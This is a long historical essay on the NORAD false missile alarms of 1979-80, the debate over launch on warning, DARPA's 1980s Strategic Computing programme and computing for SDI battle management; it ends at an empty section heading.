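At 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft and told them to start their engines, because in a real attack they would have had very little time to escape. The display then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. Soon afterwards the display showed Soviet ICBMs, and later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles too.

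Hart and Goldwater interviewed Air Force staff, who gave three reasons for rejecting the data within minutes. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not build up as they would in an attack, and the screens at different command posts did not show the same numbers.

The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference that night mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the conference triggered more precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post in Hawaii began preparing for take-off, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. The president's airborne command post taxied into position and held there, according to a Pentagon fact sheet that national security adviser Brzezinski (1980) circulated two days later.

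NORAD then returned its computers to the same configuration to find the fault. On the afternoon of 6 June the false warnings came back, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

Accounts differ on how long the alarms lasted. Bartholomew (1980) wrote in a State Department memorandum, *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, that each lasted about three minutes. NORAD's chronology, *3/6 June False Indications*, lists conferences and stray warnings over roughly half an hour on 3 June. The three-minute figure probably covers the time until the bomber crews shut down their engines, since the crews did not return to their barracks until the last conference ended.

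Investigators traced the fault to a chip that cost 46 cents. To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip was in the equipment that assembled these messages, and when it failed, it replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. A report of 000 missiles could become 002 or 200. The computer that analysed the sensor data was not at fault, and NORAD's staff did not see the errors because they had no display of the outgoing messages.

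In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, the computer scientist Borning calls this a design error as well as a hardware failure. Standard methods of detecting corrupted data already existed, but the designers had not used them for messages that reported a nuclear attack. Some doubt also remained about the diagnosis. In July Brown told President Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

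In the best-known story about the alarms, a telephone call woke Brzezinski at three in the morning. Robert Gates, a member of his staff who later ran the CIA, wrote that Odom first told Brzezinski of about 250 Soviet missiles and then of 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Because Gates blamed exercise tapes, the National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979. UPI (2019) also puts the November alarm at 3 a.m.

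Kimball dates the call to 3 June 1980, which fits the evidence better. That alarm began shortly before 3 a.m. in Washington, and a chip turning zeros into twos could produce the number 2,200. According to a later National Security Archive posting, Odom wrote that he had monitored the June conference. The June date would also fit a press report reproduced in NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), in which officials said that the November alert had not been urgent enough to notify top officials. Gates or Brzezinski may have combined the two alarms in memory.

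### Independent sensors and automatic launch

Officers could detect both errors because they had data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. The satellites and the main radars for detecting submarine missiles sent their data directly to all four major command posts. Extra computers inside NORAD would not have given the same protection, since they could all have processed the same test data. However, the radars that tracked ICBMs sent their data only to NORAD, so the other command posts depended on NORAD's analysis of it.

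A single sensor could also be wrong. On 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the West Coast indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom reported this to Brzezinski the same day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). The rules called for a conference with Brzezinski and the secretary of defense, which the duty officers considered but did not convene because no second radar had confirmed the launch. *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2022) reports that Odom found the call "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained.

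If the United States had connected its ICBMs to NORAD's processed output, with an instruction to fire at any sign of a mass attack, the system would have received detailed and plausible signs of one in November. With a launch process of about two minutes, the missiles could have left their silos, beyond recall, up to four minutes before the conference decided that the attack was false. In June the outcome would have depended on which command post's computer gave the order, because the false numbers differed between posts.

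A system that took its data straight from the sensors would not have fired on either occasion. Its designers could also have filtered out the October alarm by requiring a satellite and a radar to agree. The March 1980 alarm would have been harder to handle automatically, because the Soviet launches were real and one missile's possible landing area included part of North America. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the conference ended after five minutes, when the missiles had come down in Kamchatka. A designer could program the system to ignore an attack by so few missiles, but a few submarine missiles might be the start of an attack on Washington.

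No such automatic system existed. Bartholomew assured the secretary of state that NORAD's computer had only a "burglar alarm function" and no direct role in a decision to retaliate. Hart and Goldwater rejected any suggestion that the June alarms had brought the country close to nuclear war. An opinion article in Warrior Maven, a defence website, cites their report to argue that talk of a near miss is greatly exaggerated. That is fair for the alarms as they happened, because they came on quiet days and the sensor readings plainly contradicted the computer.

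The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the same faults could have been far more dangerous during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. He also thinks officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes to avoid admitting the system had deeper flaws. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained in November 1979 of "complacency" about false alerts, which he said were not rare.

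Hart and Goldwater also raised the opposite danger. They noticed an "air of confusion" after the officers decided that the June data were false, and asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that began amid stray warnings. Officers who have learned to distrust their screens are less likely to start a war by mistake but more likely to lose time in a real attack.

After June, NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack warning, added error checks, and installed a display of what it was sending. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers, which gave up a little speed for a better chance of being right. NORAD also got its separate test centre, which was approved in less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18. GAO, Congress's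 auditor, expected these measures to prevent similar alarms (*NORAD's Missile Warning System*), but its *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) found that the system still used incompatible computers.

### Borning's analysis of computer reliability

Borning asked whether better engineering could ever make such computers reliable enough for nuclear command. He thought it could remove many faults, including the missing error checks at NORAD. But he believed the hardest problem was the specification, which describes what a system should do in every situation that might arise, because designers can only write instructions for situations they have thought of.

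His best example dates from 5 October 1960, when NORAD's system indicated a massive Soviet missile attack with a certainty of 99.9 per cent. A new radar at Thule in Greenland had picked up echoes from the rising moon. Nothing had broken, and the program was working as its designers intended, but they had not thought about the moon. Some computer scientists hoped to make such systems reliable by proving mathematically that a program matches its specification. Borning replied that such a proof would have been useless in this case because the specification also omitted the moon.

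Engineers come to trust a complex system by using it for a long time in the conditions it was built for, but they cannot do this with nuclear command systems, because those conditions include severe crises and nuclear war. They can run simulations, but these contain only the events their designers have imagined. A real crisis could combine an unusual Soviet exercise, damaged communications and a computer fault in a way nobody had rehearsed.

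Adding backup equipment can create new faults. The first space shuttle had four main flight computers that ran the same software and a fifth that ran different software. A fix for an earlier timing error left a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would fail to synchronise when the crew switched them on, and such a failure delayed the first launch. Borning estimated that a change to a program has a 20 to 50 per cent chance of introducing a new error. He added that computers, including the artificial intelligence of his day, lack common sense and usually give no sign when a situation is beyond what they can handle.

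Despite his examples, he thought that an isolated computer or operator error was probably not a significant cause of nuclear war. He worried more about an error during a crisis in which each side's alerts were alarming the other. This is a strong argument against automated launch, where an unforeseen event could lead directly to firing. It is weaker against a policy that leaves the decision to a president, because people can notice that something is odd, as the officers did in 1979 and 1980. But their doubts can help only if the president has time to hear them, and launch on warning keeps that time very short.

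### How likely an alarm is to be real

Even a very good warning system can produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of a surprise Soviet attack in an ordinary year is 1 in 1,000, and the system never misses an attack but produces two false alarms a year serious enough for a threat assessment conference. The first two assumptions are only for illustration, but the false alarm rate matches the 18 months to June 1980, when there were three false alarms, not counting the real Soviet launches of March 1980.

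Over 1,000 such years there would be one real alarm and 2,000 false ones. The chance that any one alarm was real would be 1 in 2,001, or about 0.05 per cent. A machine that fired at every alarm would probably start a war within a year.

If a second, independent sensor confirms 99 per cent of real attacks and wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000, the expected number of confirmed alarms over the same 1,000 years is 0.99 real and 2 false. The chance that a confirmed alarm is real is then 0.99 ÷ 2.99, or 33 per cent. That is far higher than with one sensor, but a machine that fired only on confirmed alarms would still be twice as likely to respond to a mistake as to an attack.

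An attack is more likely in a crisis, so an alarm is more likely to be real. The last row assumes a 1 in 100 chance of attack during one particular week and the same false alarm rate as before.

| | Alarm from one sensor is real | Alarm confirmed by a second sensor is real |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 0.05% | 33% |
| Week of severe crisis | 21% | 99.6% |

The right-hand column holds only if the sensors are independent. If both reports pass through one faulty computer, the second adds nothing, and the chance is only the figure for one sensor. In a crisis, anyone who assumed independence would be nearly certain that an alarm was real when it was probably false.

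The results also depend on the assumed chance of attack, which nobody knows. If it were 1 in 10,000 a year, a confirmed alarm in an ordinary year would have only about a 5 per cent chance of being real. The false-alarm rate varied too. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978) told President Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960, about 0.4 a year, and that NORAD's commander had reported "no" confidence in each. At that rate, an alarm from one sensor would have about a 1 in 400 chance of being real. The later increase came as NORAD brought its new computers into service, which fits the Union of Concerned Scientists' (2016) claim that false alarms are more common when a warning system is new.

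Officers can apply this reasoning without doing the arithmetic. In peacetime they had good reason to doubt a warning of a sudden mass attack. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov also judged an alarm to be false in 1983. A machine could take account of the political situation only if somebody had entered an estimate of how likely an attack was that day.

### The case for launch on warning

The argument for launch on warning rests on the vulnerability of ICBM silos. In 1959, before the first missile-warning radars were working, Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor and White House science adviser, said that early detection could give time to fire American missiles "before they are destroyed", according to the National Security Archive. The argument seemed more urgent as Soviet missiles became more accurate.

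Supporters of launch on warning value it mainly as a deterrent. Soviet leaders would gain little by attacking silos that would be empty when their warheads arrived. The policy is also cheap compared with the main alternative of the late 1970s, a large new ICBM called the MX. The Air Force planned to shuttle the MX between many shelters so that the Soviet Union could not find it.

Science for the People reported that the physicist Richard Garwin was among the supporters of launch on warning. He argued that missiles reserved for this purpose would not need to be aimed at Soviet silos, which would already be empty. This would make them useless for a surprise attack, so the Soviet Union would have less reason to fear one. Garwin proposed elaborate safeguards and admitted that some risk of error would remain, but he thought the moral advantage of a purely retaliatory force made the risk worth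 taking.

His argument is strongest for an all-out attack with little doubt about the warning. In 1969, Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, had accepted that launch on warning was technically possible, but asked what would happen if the Soviet Union fired a few missiles, or fired by accident, or if the alarm was false. He also objected to leaving such a decision to a "preprogrammed President" with almost no time to think.

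Some opponents of launch on warning wanted more nuclear weapons. A 1979 RAND report argued that the policy would let the Soviet Union control when the United States used its ICBMs, and favored the MX because it was more flexible. The *Economist* called launch on warning "madness" after the June alarm and also favored the MX. So did William Perry, who had investigated the false events of March 1980 as the Pentagon's head of research. He said he could not discuss launch on warning "without breaking into tears", because it amounted to handing over the decision to start a world war.

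The science writer Nigel Calder doubted that a president would launch on warning. However strong the electronic evidence, a president might refuse to fire until the first warheads had exploded. That would defeat the purpose of the policy in an actual attack, but having the option might still deter one, since Soviet planners could not count on the refusal.

But keeping launch on warning available is dangerous, because the missiles must be ready to launch within minutes at all times, including during false alarms. Bruce Blair, the former launch control officer, argued that safeguards weakened after the option became part of the war plans in the late 1970s, including the requirement to confirm that an attack was under way or had already happened.

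### Survivable forces and the problem of command

The main alternative is to base deterrence on forces that can wait. Paul Warnke, a former head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, pointed out that ICBMs were less than a third of American strategic nuclear forces. He thought no aggressor could see any advantage in attacking them, since most of the submarines and bombers would remain. If he was right, the country could accept losing the silos and would not have to decide within minutes whether to launch. In 2016, the Union of Concerned Scientists used the same reasoning to urge the United States to drop launch on warning from its plans and take its silo missiles off alert. It argued that this might also persuade China not to put its own missiles on alert.

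Bombers still need an early warning, but acting on a false one does far less harm because the fastest responses can be reversed. In June 1980, Strategic Air Command ordered bomber crews to start their engines and then told them to stop. Hart and Goldwater defended the order because senior leaders would have had to take many further steps before any bomber could attack.

A more serious objection is that the command system might not survive to send the submarines an order. Hart and Goldwater warned that Soviet submarine missiles could destroy a large part of the ground-based sensors and command posts well before the ICBMs arrived, leaving the country to depend mainly on whatever aircraft had taken off in time. Military commanders disagreed about how likely this was. According to Odom (1979), in *Weekly Report*, General Ellis of Strategic Air Command feared a surprise attack by the Soviet submarines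 that patrolled close to the American coast. Admiral Train, who commanded US forces in the Atlantic, would have been more alarmed if those submarines had disappeared.

Campbell (1985), in *Nuclear War and Computer-Generated Nuclear Alerts*, took the objection furthest. A nuclear explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that can disable computers over a wide area. Because a first strike might therefore prevent any organised response, Campbell concluded that both sides had to plan to launch everything as soon as they detected an attack. The pulse is a real danger, but his conclusion does not follow, because a country that protects its equipment against the pulse and puts command posts in the air has less reason to launch at once.

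Airborne command posts solve only part of the problem. In November 1979 the president's aircraft took off quickly, but without him. In a real attack its crew might have been able to send an order to the submarines, but only if someone with the authority to give that order was alive and in contact with the crew. After the alarm, Brown told President Carter that there was still "considerable work to do" on command and communications.

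Launch on warning does not solve this problem either, because it also requires a president who is alive, informed and able to reach the forces, and requires one sooner. An attack that could destroy the command system before it ordered retaliation could also destroy it before it ordered a launch on warning. The fear of losing the leadership is therefore a reason to build a command system that can survive an attack, to authorize others in advance to give the order, or to automate part of the process, as the Soviet Union did in the 1980s with its semi-automatic Perimeter system.

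## DARPA's Strategic Computing programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the Strategic Computing programme from 1983 to 1993 to develop artificial intelligence for military use, along with the chips and computers it would need. The programme cost about $1 billion. DARPA was the new name of ARPA, where Licklider had funded interactive computing in the 1960s. In its plan for the programme, DARPA predicted that a defence against nuclear missiles would probably have to rely almost completely on automated systems, but none of the three military projects it chose to fund dealt with nuclear missiles.

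### Kahn, Cooper and the plan

Robert Kahn, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols, ran DARPA's computing office. In *DARPA's Strategic Computing Program*, Nilsson (2013) recalls that expert systems and programs for understanding speech and images were showing great promise by the early 1980s. Computers were also improving quickly. Kahn wanted to fund a broad range of research and let the uses emerge later.

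Robert Cooper, DARPA's director from 1981 to 1985, thought Congress would never pay for a "technology base" without knowing what it was for. He wanted to promise particular military systems, with dates and milestones. According to the Good Science Project, which writes about how research agencies work, Kahn thought it somewhat foolish to promise applications from uncertain research, but he eventually gave way. Cooper asked Clinton Kelly, an engineer at DARPA, to help define three applications: a robotic vehicle for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and battle management software for the Navy. *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the programme, describes them as intended to appeal to the services.

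DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan that came out of this compromise, had several layers, each of which set the requirements for the one beneath it. Military applications were at the top, followed by the abilities they needed, such as vision, speech and expert reasoning, then the computers to run these, and finally the chips. The robotic vehicle, for example, needed an expert system that had about 6,500 rules and could apply 7,000 rules a second. Existing expert systems averaged about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. DARPA therefore wanted computers with many processors working in parallel, and better chips to build them with.

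The budget for the first three years, in millions of dollars, shows that Kahn got much of what he wanted.

| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | Share of three-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military applications | 6 | 15 | 27 | 16% |
| Technology base | 26 | 50 | 83 | 54% |
| Infrastructure, such as networks and shared computers | 16 | 27 | 36 | 27% |
| Programme support | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3% |
| Total | 50 | 95 | 150 | |

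DARPA expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years. The applications that had persuaded Congress received less than a sixth of the money at the start, but DARPA expected their share to grow in the late 1980s.

### The prediction about nuclear missiles

In a chapter on why the armed forces needed better computers, DARPA argued that weapons had become faster and longer-ranged, so battles unfolded more quickly and people often had to make complex decisions in very little time. Its most extreme example was the projected defence against nuclear missiles. DARPA thought such a defence would have to react so fast that it was likely that "almost complete reliance will have to be placed on automated systems". President Reagan had called for a missile defence seven months earlier, in a speech that led to the Strategic Defense Initiative.

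The passage is about shooting down missiles already in flight. It does not mention retaliation or suggest that a machine should launch American nuclear weapons. It is still a clear example of the decision-speed argument, because DARPA reasoned directly from a shortage of time to a need for automation. DARPA asserted that people would be too slow but did not show it, since it gave no figures for the number of decisions or the time available.

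DARPA also did not claim that machines could do the job well enough. In the next sentence it warned that the factors affecting the decisions would be very complex and unpredictable. A page earlier it had written that computers with inflexible logic were of limited value in unpredictable situations. It also noted that commanders were worried about how autonomous systems would behave as peace turned into war, when the rules on using force might change quickly. The passage describes a problem that DARPA thought better computers might help with, and the plan did not contain a design for a missile defence.

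Nuclear war comes up in two other parts of the plan. DARPA wrote that much of the technology for naval battle management could also support missile defence "with different data", along with Army operations and logistics. The plan also included money for production lines to make chips from gallium arsenide, which tolerates about 100 times as much radiation as silicon. DARPA wanted circuits that could work after a dose of 50 million rads, roughly 100,000 times the lethal dose for a person. It said that communication and surveillance systems able to survive a strategic conflict would be important parts of a space-based battle management system. The chips are the programme's clearest practical connection to nuclear war, but they were components rather than systems for making decisions about it.

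The programme's name has caused some of the confusion, because "strategic" in military writing often refers to long-range nuclear forces. The Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984) said that most of the applications were in tactical warfare, "as may not be evident from this title". The board advises the Pentagon on science, and the report was written by a task force that Cooper had sponsored and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg chaired.

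The task force listed missile defence among seven promising military uses of the new technology, and the board's chairman wrote that DARPA was actively considering the ones it had not yet adopted. But the appendix on missile defence concluded that such a system "does not appear to need machine intelligence". It argued that engineers would understand tracking, assigning weapons and checking for hits well enough to program them conventionally, and that artificial intelligence would be slower in a system with no time to spare. The appendix gave its writers' opinion, not an agreed view of the task force, but it shows that the need for speed could count against artificial intelligence as well as for it, since a missile defence might need automation but have little use for expert systems.

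The writers saw more use for artificial intelligence in assessing a crisis before an attack, when it could help leaders find alternatives to a nuclear exchange. They also suggested using it to manage the rules of engagement, which govern when forces may release weapons, because these rules would change with world tensions. Of all their ideas, this came closest to the authority to use force, but they raised it only as a possibility.

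The 1983 plan contains no project to choose nuclear targets, authorise a nuclear strike or launch a missile, though popular accounts have suggested a much closer link to nuclear weapons. Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* compares the programme to the fictional computer in the *Terminator* films, which takes control of American nuclear weapons and starts a war. Gizmodo cites the programme's connection with Reagan's missile defence, whose goal it describes as an automated or semi-automated response to Soviet missiles. The technological connection is real, since missile defence could have used the programme's computers and chips. DARPA's later Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, which was not part of the 1983 plan, came closer to nuclear command because it dealt with revising strike plans.

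### Battle management for an aircraft carrier

The Navy project is the best guide to what DARPA meant by putting artificial intelligence into command. The commander of an aircraft carrier and its accompanying ships has to follow air, surface and submarine threats at the same time. Existing military computer networks could deliver information to the commander, but DARPA thought that none of them directly helped with inventing options, judging uncertainty or weighing conflicting goals.

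DARPA wanted the software to work through the following steps:

1. Collect data on enemy forces, the group's own ships and aircraft, electronic signals, the current strike plan and the weather, and display them as one picture.
2. Suggest what the enemy might intend, rank the possibilities by likelihood and explain the ranking.
3. Propose courses of action, based on past experience and on what each side's forces could do.
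4. Run a very fast simulation of each course of action to estimate the outcome.
5. Compare the outcomes by how well they protected the group, how much damage they did to the enemy and whether they followed the rules of engagement.
6. After the commander had chosen, write the operation plan and send it out.
7. Compare events with the simulation and warn if the plan needed to change.

At the end of each phase of the fighting, the software would also revise its own rules in the light of what had happened.

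This is decision support, because the commander makes the choice after the fifth step and before the sixth, but it would have been a very strong form of it. The software would have supplied the options, forecasts and scores as well as the ranking, so a commander in a hurry might have had little to go on except that ranking. It was also to estimate what an enemy was thinking, a different kind of problem from the geometric one SAGE's computers had solved when they recommended which interceptor could reach a bomber.

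DARPA estimated that the system would need about 20,000 rules and a computer that could run 10 billion instructions a second. The most powerful conventional computers of the time could run 30 to 40 million, so the system needed one at least 250 times as fast.

Writing the rules might have been harder than building the computer. The Defense Science Board reported that expert systems had until recently cost about $1,000 per rule. At that price, 20,000 rules would have cost $20 million, more than 40 per cent of the three-year budget for all the military applications. The board also compared a typical laboratory demonstration with a system on which lives would depend. The demonstration used 100 rules and 10,000 items of data, and could take a day to answer. The real system would need 10,000 rules and 10 million items of data, and would have to answer within a second.

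### General Electric's software for uncertain evidence

A commander at sea rarely knows for certain what a radar contact is, so simple if-then rules were not enough. With DARPA funding, researchers at General Electric built the Reasoning with Uncertainty Module (RUM), a program that attached a degree of certainty to every fact and rule. Piero Bonissone, Stephen Gans and Keith Decker described it in 1987. They tested it in a simulated war game, where it helped one player work out which reports referred to the same ship or aircraft, what type it was and whether it was a threat.

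RUM gave each statement two numbers between 0 and 1. The lower number measured how far the evidence supported the statement, and the upper number measured how far the evidence left it possible. A score of 0.4 to 0.9 for "this is a cruiser" meant that the contact might well be a cruiser but much was still unknown, which a single figure such as 0.65 would not have shown.

Each rule also had a strength, and RUM had five formulas for combining certainties. A made-up example shows why the choice of formula mattered. Suppose the software assigns a certainty of 0.8 that a signal comes from a kind of radar that cruisers carry, and 0.7 that it came from the ship being tracked. A rule with a strength of 0.9 identifies the ship as a cruiser if both are true. The table shows the lower number that three of the formulas would give when applied first to the two pieces of evidence and then to the rule.

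| Formula | Both pieces of evidence are true | The ship is a cruiser |
|---|---|---|
| Take the smaller number | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Multiply the numbers | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Add them and subtract 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Multiplying the probabilities is right when the pieces of evidence are independent. Taking the smaller number suits evidence that tends to be true or false together. The last formula gives the most cautious estimate, the lowest probability consistent with the evidence.

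The same reports and the same rule could therefore produce a confidence of 40 per cent or 70 per cent that the software had found a cruiser, depending on the formula it used. The designers had to specify which formula fitted which kind of evidence, and they could be wrong. The same question of whether sources were independent had arisen with NORAD's sensors. RUM was an advance because it made such assumptions visible, but it could not detect by itself that two of its sources shared a fault if nobody had entered that information.

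### Situations outside the rules

Critics thought better hardware would not make expert systems reliable in unexpected situations. In 1984 Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman wrote an assessment of the programme for Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group of computer scientists that had formed out of concern about nuclear war. They objected that DARPA wanted to use artificial intelligence to deal with unexpected situations, where computers were least reliable. Jonathan Jacky, a computer specialist at the University of Washington, also argued that expert systems fail in situations their rules do not cover. Such situations are common in war, partly because each side tries to create them for the other.

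Some of the critics were questioning their own field's main funder. The Department of Defense had been the largest funder of advanced computer science in the United States since the early 1960s, according to War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs.

People who worked on military expert systems had similar doubts. Marsh (1986), in *Guide to Defense & Aerospace Expert Systems*, a survey for the defence industry, quotes Mike McCown of the Rome Air Development Center, an Air Force laboratory, who called inflexibility the systems' main shortcoming. They could not handle information that their stored knowledge did not explicitly cover, even when it closely resembled something that was covered. Experts therefore had to keep updating the rules, which McCown thought was unacceptable in a quickly changing world. Michael Crone and David Hall, two engineers from defence companies, concluded that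 expert systems did not come close to solving battlefield or space-defence problems in real time, though later advances might change that.

DARPA had answered this kind of objection in the 1983 plan with an example from a recent war, in which a radar was supposed to follow aircraft automatically. The enemy, who owned the same model, sent in groups of four aircraft that suddenly flew off in four directions. The radar tracked the middle of the group and lost all four. The solution was logically simple, but programmers at home needed several days to write and test new software and send it to the front. DARPA argued that an expert system would be easier to correct, because its rules were separate from the rest of the program and people could change them quickly.

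Adding a rule after a failure can work in a war that lasts weeks, although soldiers would still lose the first engagement before they could add it. A nuclear attack may leave no next engagement, so someone would have to notice the failure, understand it and write a correct rule during the attack. People with time to do that would probably also have time to make the decision themselves.

DARPA also planned research on reasoning with missing or unreliable data, and on systems that learned from experience. These abilities might eventually have answered the objection, but in 1983 they were only goals. The Defense Science Board, which supported the programme, warned against believing that anyone knew exactly how to make a computer understand a changing battle. It said researchers could solve "primitive toy problems" of this kind, but that moving from those to real problems would be harder than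 moving from a hardware design to a working model. It still considered the opportunities large enough to justify the effort.

John Darrah, chief scientist of the Air Force Space Command, which was responsible for missile warning, told Marsh's publication that the command would be "very cautious" about using artificial intelligence in early warning and attack assessment. He said this work depended mainly on recognising patterns, which the human brain then did best, and he did not want to underestimate what people could do. The Space Command and NORAD already ran between 20 and 30 million lines of code, and Darrah thought that certifying artificial intelligence for use there would require new techniques.

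Robert McArthur, a consultant whose firm built expert systems, feared that people who used the systems would stop exercising their own judgement and gradually lose their skill. Such a loss would have been serious at NORAD, where the false attack warnings of 1979 and 1980 had shown how much depended on officers' judgement.

### What the programme achieved

The fullest account of the results is Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding. Roland writes that a DARPA office director feared a favourable history would look like a whitewash and an unfavourable one would help the agency's enemies. The historians never got full access to DARPA's records, but former staff gave them many documents kept in attics and garages. Roland and Shiman found that people who had worked on the programme disagreed about its goals and achievements,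 though most believed it had made a historic contribution to computing.

The programme had its best results in the supporting technologies. DARPA aimed to recognise spoken sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary by 1988. The Good Science Project reports that by 1987 Carnegie Mellon University had a system that could recognise 1,000 words at normal speaking speed with more than 90 per cent accuracy. DARPA had also hoped for computers with 1,000 processors working together. The Connection Machine, which it helped pay for, had up to 65,536 very simple processors.

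The military applications did less well. The Pilot's Associate was supposed to help a fighter pilot by watching the aircraft's systems, assessing threats and revising the mission plan. In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated a version in a simulated cockpit, where it dealt with a stuck fuel valve, planned a new mission and advised the pilot how to evade an attack. But it needed 180 minutes of computing for a 30-minute flight. Its managers had expected this and were counting on faster computers. A second successful demonstration followed in 1989. The Air Force then tried to turn it into a system that could fly in combat, but by about 1991 it was clear that the project would not be finished.

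Speed was the main reason for building the Pilot's Associate, since a pilot in combat receives more information than one person can handle. In the 1988 demonstration, however, the pilot could have thought faster than the machine. Slow hardware caused the delay, which was temporary, but it shows that a computer is not always quicker than a person. A program that had to weigh many rules and uncertain reports could take much longer than one that calculated an interception course.

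The Navy got some software it could use, but for a more modest job than DARPA had described. Texas Instruments built an expert system called FRESH for Pacific Fleet headquarters. It tracked which ships were ready for duty and suggested replacements when one dropped out. This work suited an expert system well because staff officers already did it by known procedures, they had time to check the answer, and the software did not have to guess an enemy's intentions during a battle.

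DARPA also wanted general-purpose software on which many expert systems could be built. Roland and Shiman call their chapter on this work "The Search for the Generic Expert System", and one of its sections "The Failure to Connect". For each new application, somebody still had to collect and write down a large amount of specialised knowledge. By 1993 the programme had not produced the adaptable machine intelligence that was its main goal.

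The programme had no clear end. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, DARPA's managers moved their attention to a government-wide effort to build faster supercomputers, which had better results and more support in Congress. Roland and Shiman describe this period under the title "The Disappearance of Strategic Computing". The parallel computers outlasted the artificial intelligence applications they were originally meant to run.

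## Battle management for the Strategic Defense Initiative

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was an American research programme to find ways of destroying nuclear missiles in flight. President Reagan announced it in March 1983, and newspapers soon called it Star Wars. DARPA's plan of the same year had used missile defence only as an extreme example of a job too fast for people, but for SDI speed was the central difficulty. The best time to hit a missile was in the first few minutes after launch, and any missile that survived those minutes would split into many smaller targets. This gave SDI a stronger case for automation than any earlier American nuclear system.

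### The three phases of a missile's flight

In 1985 the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), the Pentagon office that ran the programme, asked a panel from industry, government and universities to study the computing it would need. The panel was called the Eastport Study Group, and the durations below come from its report, *Summer Study 1985* (1985).

| Phase | Duration for an ICBM | Targets | Main computing tasks |
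|---|---|---|---|
| Boost | several minutes | rockets with their engines burning | detect each launch, locate the rocket, assign a weapon and check whether it hit |
| Midcourse | 20 to 30 minutes | warheads and decoys coasting through space | follow every object, tell warheads from decoys, predict where the warheads will land and decide which to attack first |
| Terminal | as little as 40 seconds | warheads falling through the atmosphere | guide ground-based rockets to the remaining warheads |

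A rocket in its boost phase is easy to find because its engine gives off an enormous amount of energy. The rocket is also large and fragile. After the engine burns out, the rocket releases a "bus", a small vehicle that carries about ten warheads and sends each on a slightly different path. The bus can also release decoys. Once these objects enter the atmosphere, air resistance separates the light decoys from the heavy warheads, but by then there may be less than a minute left.

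In a hypothetical attack by 1,000 missiles, the defence would have 1,000 targets in the boost phase. If each missile then released ten warheads, and ten decoys for every warhead, the defence would have to track 110,000 objects in midcourse. Destroying half the missiles in the boost phase would remove 55,000 of them. The number of decoys is an assumption, but any large number gives the defence a strong reason to shoot before the buses separate.

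Weapons for the boost phase had to be in orbit to get close enough in time. The panel assumed that each could reach about 2,000 kilometres, or about 2.5 per cent of the Earth's surface. If all the missiles came from one place, only one weapon in 40 would be within range, so a defence that needed 1,000 shots would have to keep 40,000 in orbit. If the launch sites were spread over an area of 1,000 by 2,000 kilometres, about 10 per cent of the weapons would be within range.

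Missiles launched from submarines might have almost no midcourse phase. The defence would then have to hit them as they rose or as they came down, with little time between the two.

### Permission to fire

In 1984 senators, reportedly Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden, questioned Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, and George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, about computers starting a defensive response without the president. Nobody had yet designed such a system, and contractors did not begin comparing possible designs until early 1985. But the problem the senators raised was real, because assessing the warning and briefing the president would probably take at least 13 minutes, and the boost phase would be over before the president could begin to decide.

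A person could still have made the decision. A duty officer could have been given authority to switch on the defence, or a president could have given permission in advance during a crisis. But an officer would have had very little time to check the warning. The conference on the false alarm of November 1979 took almost six minutes, and waiting for a similar one might have used up much or all of the boost phase.

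The Eastport Study Group proposed dividing the orbiting sensors and weapons into local "battle groups" that would choose their own targets, but it wanted people to control permission to fire. It wrote that the system could make permission as hard to get for one group as for the whole defence. A commander could also arm only some of the groups, to match the size of the attack. People would therefore make one or a few decisions, leaving the thousands that followed to the computers.

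The panel also suggested that the software show how uncertain its information was. A report of 600 launches, give or take 400, would mean the sensors disagreed and the warning was doubtful. A report of 600, give or take 4, would be a much better reason to activate the defence. As with NORAD's warnings, the smaller margin justifies more confidence only if the sensors are independent.

The case for leaving out the president was weaker for midcourse and terminal defence. An ICBM's warheads coast for 20 to 30 minutes, so a president who could be reached might still have time to authorise firing at them. Getting permission in time was hardest for the boost phase, and it would have become harder if the Soviet Union had built rockets that burned out faster, as the panel expected it might.

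### Defensive weapons and nuclear missiles

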